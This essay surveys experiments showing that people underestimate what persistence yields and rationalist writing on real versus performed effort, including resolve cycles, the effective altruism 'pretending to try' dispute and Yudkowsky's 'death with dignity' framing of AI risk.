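The most direct evidence on giving up early comes from Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*. A week before Thanksgiving, they asked 24 students to think of original things to eat or drink at the dinner. After ten minutes, the students had an average of about 22 ideas each. They correctly predicted that they would slow down over the next ten minutes, but they expected about 10 more ideas and came up with 15. Outside raters also found the later ideas slightly more original, at 1.88 on a three-point scale compared with 1.76 for the early ones.

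Lucas and Nordgren used the same procedure for other tasks. People worked for a while, predicted what they would produce in a second period of the same length, and then worked for that period.

| Task | Participants | Minutes | Predicted | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving food and drink | 24 students | 10 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 109 online | 4 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Words from seven letters | 128 online | 4 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
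| Advertising slogans | 105 online | 4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Creative uses of peanut butter | 99 online | 2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Finding a word that links three others | 75 online | 4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Endings for a comedy scene | 45 comedy performers | 4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Maths problems | 74 online | 4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

The maths result is the exception, and the difference there isn't statistically significant. In another of the studies, people underestimated themselves at maths, but only a little. Lucas and Nordgren suggest that people underestimate themselves because creative work feels difficult even when it is going well. Most ideas lead nowhere, and people can't easily tell whether they are getting closer to a good one, so they take feeling stuck as a sign that they are running out of ideas. On the word-linking task, people who had found the first period harder underestimated themselves more.

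In a separate study, people who made no prediction produced an average of 8.65 further uses for the box, practically the same as the 8.70 from people who did. This suggests that predictions were not raising output by acting as targets.

The comedy performers averaged seven years of experience and still guessed too low, and neither experience nor training predicted the size of the error. Later work by the same two researchers did find a difference linked to experience. According to beSpacific's *People underestimate the value of persistence for creative performance*, they found a widespread belief that creativity drops off with time, which they named the "creative-cliff illusion", but people who do a lot of creative work held this belief less often. People who believed in the drop more strongly also came up with fewer creative ideas.

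Lucas and Nordgren also tested whether people would quit early, as well as predict too little. Ninety-one online participants spent four minutes thinking of ways for a cancer charity to raise donations, earning two cents per idea. They could then pay to continue for another four minutes or switch to an unrelated task with no bonus. They knew that earlier participants had averaged five more ideas, worth ten cents. The share who continued was 70% when it cost one cent and 38% when it cost six. Those who quit earned 17 cents on average, compared with 37 for those who paid to continue and 30 for a separate group who had to continue and paid no fee.

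This shows that people turn down extra work that would probably pay, but the difference in earnings makes the mistake look bigger than it was. The quitters earned bonuses for four minutes and everyone else for eight, so the quitters were almost certain to earn less. At the higher price, an average participant would have made a profit of four cents for four more minutes of hard thinking. Someone who found the task unpleasant could reasonably decide that this wasn't worth it, as with plan C in the earlier example when the prize was small. People's choices followed how hard the first four minutes had felt more closely than how many ideas they had produced, which is better evidence of error.

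People can quit early without having swapped their goal. Someone who wants only the money will stop too soon if she underestimates what she could still earn. Early quitting therefore supports Yudkowsky's observation, but underestimation is a competing explanation for it. The remedy also differs, because someone who underestimates needs better information about what another attempt is likely to bring, rather than to care about the result again. Underestimation is also closer to Yoda's diagnosis that Luke failed because he didn't believe.

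An experiment could separate these two explanations by telling people accurately what more work would yield and then raising the stakes. People who had guessed too low should keep working, while those who only wanted to have tried should still stop. The charity study is a partial test, since participants knew the average return and many still quit. But the stakes were only a few cents, so the study can't show whether they only wanted to have tried or reasonably disliked the work.

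The tasks in these studies also lasted only 4 to 20 minutes, so the results are relevant to complaints about people who quit after five minutes but are little guide to projects that take years. Kellogg Insight (2016), a publication of the business school where Nordgren teaches, cautions that the results may not extend to hours, days or weeks, and that there is no formula for knowing when one has found the best solution. Nordgren's rule is to judge the solutions found so far and to keep going if they are inadequate. This makes stopping depend on the result, as Yudkowsky wanted, but it doesn't cover when to abandon a problem that has yielded no adequate solution.

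## Later rationalist writing on real and performed effort

In 2015, Nate Soares, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the practical question of how to stop trying to try, which these experiments don't address. He thought many people wrongly pictured "actually trying" as the same activity with more willpower.

### Keeping the goal in the background

Someone who is only trying to try to cure ageing might talk about joining a biology start-up or getting a degree. Soares expects that a person who actually tries will work through a long series of small, specific problems and rarely stop to ask whether she is curing ageing. This is duller than imagining that she does the same things as the first person but succeeds through grim determination.

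Soares compares this with exercise. If you sprint up and down a field intending to exhaust yourself, at every pause you can decide that you have done enough, and it takes willpower to go on. A soccer player probably runs harder without debating whether to stop, because she is trying to score. Soares describes his own job in the same way. If he had set out to "try to run MIRI well", he would have read books about running institutes and worried about what the board thought of him. Instead he looked at his list of priorities, picked the institute's biggest bottleneck and worked on that.

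In another of Soares's examples, a friend at school who had taken up fencing tossed him a sabre and, after a few exchanges, told him that the aim was to hit the friend, not the friend's sword. Soares improved by thinking more about the aim, whereas the soccer player does better by thinking less about exercise. In both cases, attention moves from one's own performance to something in the world, a goal or an opponent. This is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between flipping a switch and having a plan for flipping it.

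The advice assumes that somebody already knows how to divide up the problem. Soares had a priority list, but a person facing a problem that nobody knows how to approach has none, and she may pick subproblems because they are easy to finish.

A week later Soares (So8res) suggested spending a few weeks refusing to use the word "try", or any synonym, about oneself. Someone who says "I'm trying to solve this maths problem" expects to solve it or to fail, and if she fails she can say that she tried. Without the word, she has to say that she is using one approach, has two more in reserve, and will ask for help if all of them fail, so when one approach fails she just moves on to the next.

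The description should be detailed enough that each step is something the person is definitely doing. When Soares describes his own work this way, he often finds that he is doing something silly. "Trying to write the opening paragraph" turned out to mean sitting in front of a screen until the words came to him, and once he noticed this he could sketch an outline on a whiteboard instead. Sometimes the honest description is "waiting for enough time to pass that I can give up". Describing effort in this detail is a good test for performed effort, meaning effort whose real function is to let someone say that she tried, because she can hardly write that sentence down and carry on.

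Soares accepts some uses of the word "trying." It is useful to say "I'm trying to prove this lemma; can you help?", and a runner in tenth place can't seriously claim to be winning the race. His rule of thumb is that other people may say you are trying to save someone's life, but you should say that you are doing chest compressions and recalling your CPR training.

MacIver (2020), in *Don't just try harder*, gives an example of a problem the exercise can reveal. A friend wanted to go to bed earlier and couldn't. When MacIver asked what the friend had tried, the answer was "I've tried going to bed earlier." MacIver replied that this was the goal, and asked again. The friend may have made a sincere effort every night for months, but the answer contains no method, so there is nothing in it to improve or replace.

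### Five minutes by the clock

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on thinking and acting better, turned the joke about Luke's five minutes into an exercise called the resolve cycle. According to *Resolve Cycles*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, Kenzi Amodei largely developed the exercise while helping people after workshops.

You choose a problem of any size and set a timer for five minutes. In that time you try to solve the problem completely, not to plan a solution. Any remaining step should be effortless, such as opening a parcel when it arrives. The problem counts as solved if it would stay solved even if you ran on autopilot from then on. If it isn't solved when the timer rings, you spend another five minutes listing actions that would each take five minutes or less. Then you set the timer a third time and do the most promising one.

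In 2018 the LessWrong writer alkjash used the exercise for the second day of a thirty-day course and called it the Yoda timer. He quoted both Yoda and the invented Lucas. To him, trying felt like pushing against his own resistance, while doing felt like pushing against reality, and he wanted readers to learn to notice the difference. LessWrong's *Five minute timers*, an index of posts on the method, defines a Yoda timer as "A timebox wherein you Actually Try".

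CFAR tentatively suggests that this may help because, with only five minutes at stake, people stop rejecting odd ideas before looking at them, stop asking whether the task is worth the time, and needn't decide whether they are ready for a large commitment. This fits Soares's account, since the timer removes a kind of self-monitoring and doesn't call for more willpower. *Resolve Cycles* calls the evidence "anecdotally strong", but says that all the theorising is post-hoc and untested, and that the method lacks the research support CFAR claims for some of its other techniques.

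One reader of alkjash's course had for years avoided anything that called for white vinegar because the lid was annoying to open, and realised within twenty seconds that another brand would have a different lid. A CFAR instructor described a participant who had no job, rang a friend and got one before the timer went off. However, alkjash had told readers to begin with their five easiest problems and to post their most successful fixes, so the comments are weak evidence of how often using the timer fails. They show that people leave some very easy problems alone for years. The experiments on persistence also give the method some indirect support, since participants underestimated what they would produce in a few more minutes.

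A resolve cycle is meant to cure merely trying, but it can become another instance of it, like the five dutiful minutes Yudkowsky imagined. CFAR partly guards against this by setting a demanding condition for success. It then relaxes that condition by telling people who made no progress to pat themselves on the back if they stayed on the problem and ruled out bad options. That is fair if they really ruled something out, which they can check by writing down what it was.

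*Just Another Five Minutes* (2025), by a community organiser, describes a different way the method can go wrong. The organiser's work consists of reimbursing local meetups for food, signing a venue's contract, answering messages and adding a line to an article. On a typical day the organiser may finish thirty-one tasks, only one of which takes more than five minutes. Three years contain 315,360 five-minute spans. The organiser calls this number nonsense, since nobody works around the clock, but uses it to show that a great many of them have gone. Most of the ambitious projects on the to-do list are still unfinished. In the comments the organiser names a few, including a proper comparison to find out whether the groups that teach rationality improve what they think they improve.

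Each of these tasks would pass Soares's test. The organiser isn't "trying" to reimburse anybody and has no idle behaviour to expose. The large goal went into the background, as he recommends, and mostly stayed there while messages came in. So real work at each step isn't enough. Someone also has to check occasionally whether the steps lead to the goal, even though the timer is supposed to stop this kind of checking.

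### Strain and exhortation

In 2018 alkjash suggested that it might be enough to make desperate efforts all the time. By 2020 he was worried about what such advice did to people. In his circle, he wrote, people measured how hard they were trying by how much they suffered. When he studied mathematics as a child, his mother took signs of fatigue to mean that he was doing his best, and if he smiled for too long she increased his hours. He imagined a crowd hurling themselves at closed front doors. In the scene, he asks one man why he doesn't try the doorknob, and the man replies in tears, holding his bloody shoulder, that he is trying as hard as he can.

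This adds a high-effort case to Yudkowsky's account of trying to try. Unlike the person with the lottery ticket, who stops too early and after little effort, the man at the door works hard and doesn't stop, yet he too is pursuing evidence of effort instead of the result. Looking for low-effort plans therefore won't catch every case. The moral credit that observers give for hard work may encourage the high-effort kind, and one commenter admitted to suffering conspicuously in the hope that colleagues would forgive poor results.

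As a remedy, alkjash proposed the rule that if it hurts, you are probably doing it wrong. A critic answered that elite athletes endure a lot of pain, and that people might make further gains in intellectual work the same way. In reply, alkjash narrowed his claim. He didn't deny that useful work can be painful, but he argued that anyone who measures effort by pain will overlook pleasant methods that work better.

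Another commenter showed how both of them could be right. Suppose you list a hundred ways to earn money for charity and cross out every one that is both more painful and less effective than some other. Among the rest, you can get better results only by accepting more pain. That needn't be true of the original hundred, so someone who picks a method because it hurts may easily pick one that should have been crossed out. A top athlete has already ruled out most of the methods that are worse in both ways, while the man at the door hasn't begun to.

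In the same year Neel Nanda, another LessWrong writer, criticised telling people, including yourself, to try harder. At the end of a productivity coaching session, he had agreed to do several things before the next one. He thought they were good ideas and was happy to do them, but he forgot them all. He decided his mistake was relying on a "Try Harder button". Each time he remembered a task, he felt more motivated, but nothing else changed. He suggests imagining that two weeks have passed and the task isn't done. If that wouldn't surprise you, you don't have a plan yet. A plan might involve promising a friend that you will do the task, or giving them money that they return only when it is finished.

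One reader objected that he does get more done when he presses the button, though he can't press it every day or count on doing so next week. Nanda agreed that it is sometimes useful but said that people rely on it far too much. Another reader, responding to a similar complaint, said that setting alarms and changing tools are themselves ways of trying harder. That depends on how "trying harder" is defined, but it fits Yudkowsky's view that a person who wants a result will look for whatever brings it about. In *Welcome to Useful Fictions*, Cate Hall describes a related idea, agency, as a learnable capacity to see and act on all the freedom that life offers. Determination does little for a person who doesn't notice the available options.

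### The dispute over pretending to try

The performed effort described so far is mostly meant to convince oneself, but in a movement other people are watching too. Ben Kuhn's *A critique of effective altruism* (2013) applied the distinction between real and performed effort to effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to look for the best ways to improve the world. Kuhn wrote the critique as an exercise in arguing against his own beliefs, so it is harsher than his actual views.

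Kuhn uses "pretending to try" to mean responding to social pressure by taking the first idea for improving the world that comes to mind. He had once planned to improve the world with software that checks mathematical proofs, and programming and mathematics happened to be what he was best at. He uses "actually trying" to mean comparing the options and taking the best one. He later chose to run a student group because he thought it would do more good, although he considered himself a fairly bad leader and didn't much enjoy it.

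Kuhn accused effective altruists of "pretending to actually try". He said they had noticed the distinction between real and performed effort, assumed that noticing it was enough, and then picked whatever they liked from the options the movement considered acceptable. One of his examples is a poet who asks a Facebook group for the best utilitarian arguments for becoming an effective altruist poet.

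Kuhn explained the mechanism in an interview, *Ben Kuhn on the effective altruist movement*. If some people want to do good and others want to look as if they do, the second group will support projects that look good, such as PlayPumps, merry-go-rounds that pumped water as children played on them. PlayPumps won money and celebrity endorsements but proved very expensive, inefficient and prone to breaking down. Effective altruists are harder to fool, so a person who wants to impress them must do more good than one who wants to impress the public, but she may still be aiming to impress. By the time of the interview, Kuhn thought the problem was real but "probably not huge".

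Katja Grace defended pretending to try in *In praise of pretending to really try*. She argued that communities change behaviour mainly by letting people see what others do and approve of, so most of what a person does because she belongs to one will look like pretending. If critics shame her for it, she probably won't become a purer altruist and may just do less. If she works harder in response, she is still responding to social pressure, so she has only become a better pretender. Grace therefore wants communities to raise the standard of the pretence by pointing out concrete things that a person who was really trying would do.

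One commenter's experience supports her. He had wanted to be a professor, and after he came across effective altruism he found arguments that this was the best way to do good. He later saw that he had been pretending, but the pretence had included a plan to give away about 30% of his salary, and he hadn't planned to give anything before. Kuhn still worried that if people argue for a conclusion because they have a personal stake in it, the group will find it harder to change its mind, and a higher standard of pretence doesn't obviously help with that.

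Grace also defines "really trying" very strictly, as directing all of one's effort to the actions with the highest expected value. Hardly anyone does this, and as the objection from low stakes showed, someone who openly makes a limited effort isn't pretending. Her proposal is still the most practical one in the dispute, but it depends on observers who can tell good work from bad. That is much harder with research on an unsolved problem than with donations, which they can count.

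### Trying to survive advanced AI

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained about people who called Friendly AI impossible and would have been content just to have tried. By 2021 he was very pessimistic himself. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is a transcript of a chat he held that September with invited participants, most of them anonymous, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities or better. When one of them asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, Yudkowsky said technical. Even if a handful of projects cooperated well, he saw nothing they could do to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone. He spoke of trying to "die with more dignity on the mainline" (the course of events he thought most likely), because people who did so would be better placed to use a miracle if one came.

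On 1 April 2022 he turned this into general advice, which commenters took seriously despite the date. He told people to stop aiming for humanity to survive and instead aim to raise the log-odds of survival, which he called dignity. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and with base-2 logarithms each doubling of the odds adds one point. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival earns about one point, while going from 50% to 51% earns about 0.06, so a small improvement counts for much more when survival is unlikely.

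This looks like the swap Yudkowsky warned against, and a LessWrong writer who sympathised with him said so. The writer observed that people who see no decent chance of success tend to do nothing, and that changing one's psychology is hard. They can adopt a false hope, which then distorts other beliefs, or change the goal. The writer compared the new goal to trying to try, but thought it would corrupt decisions less than false hope would.

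Whether it corrupts them at all depends partly on the arithmetic. If each plan leads to a known chance of survival, the plan with the highest chance also has the highest log-odds, so aiming for "dignity" leads to the same choice as aiming to "win". The choices can differ when a plan's resulting chance of survival is uncertain. Suppose the chance of survival is now 1%, and compare two invented plans.

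| Plan | What it does | Overall chance of survival | Average points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Raises the chance to 2% for certain | 2% | 1.01 |
| Gamble | Raises it to 20% one time in ten, otherwise leaves it at 1% | 2.9% | 0.46 |

Someone who wants humanity to survive should take the gamble, and so should someone who works out the overall chance of survival and then takes its log-odds. But someone who adds up the dignity she can expect to earn will choose the steady plan, which makes humanity more likely to die. The new goal is therefore compatible with "Win, or fail" only if she works out the overall chance before taking the log-odds.

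The larger problem is psychological. People can't measure how much they have changed humanity's odds, so they have to judge their own efforts, and they do so generously. The scale also has no end point, and people can claim to have earned a little dignity for almost any work on AI safety. A commenter who defended the idea compared it to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath instead of believing in a miracle. The commenter is honest about the odds, but soldiers can keep that resolution and still lose the battle.

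Critics in the comments raised the same worry. One said that helping humanity to die with dignity felt like giving up, and that he wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it as for a future he wanted. Another said that nature grades people on what happens and not on how hard they try, which is very close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. The most sensible reply was that people who insist on winning may lose touch with reality, while people who accept probable defeat may lose their motivation, so each person should find out which attitude works for her. *A simple argument for trying less hard* gives a reason to take the danger of losing touch with reality seriously. It suggests that wanting any outcome distorts how a person sees the world, perhaps too deeply for her to correct by deciding to be objective, though it leaves open whether the case for trying harder outweighs this.

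Dignity also limits what people may do to win, which the 2008 slogan did not. One reader summarised the advice as saying that anyone planning something rash that most people would consider bad should assume that most people are right. Another commenter rejected the limit and would have broken moral rules for an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of winning. When the gain is that small, an error in estimating it could easily be larger than the gain itself, so the limit is sound even for someone who cares only about the result.

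Others dislike the demand for heroic effort altogether. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, objects to an exercise in which people plan every move of a puzzle game before making any. Its proposer offered it as a lesson for alignment in case humanity gets only one attempt. People found it hard, as intended, but the moral annoyed Vaintrob because it treated shortcuts as cheating and "trying harder" as the only respectable approach. The exercise makes sense if failure would be fatal, but a person who wants to survive should also ask whether she can avoid having only one attempt.

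Cold Takes' *Useful vices for wicked problems* goes further and advises people to back away from a problem that seems impossible and "fight another day", when they will solve a different problem from the one they set out to solve. That is good advice for a researcher who can choose her questions, but it suits alignment less well. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, solving a related problem won't keep anyone alive unless it helps with the original one.

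Yudkowsky has since acted on his own advice. In a 2023 *Time* magazine article, he called for a moratorium on further AI training runs, although he thought governments were very unlikely to agree. He said in an interview that it seemed foolish and undignified not even to try to say it. He had assumed the idea had no popular support, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were more open to it, and he admitted he might have been wrong.
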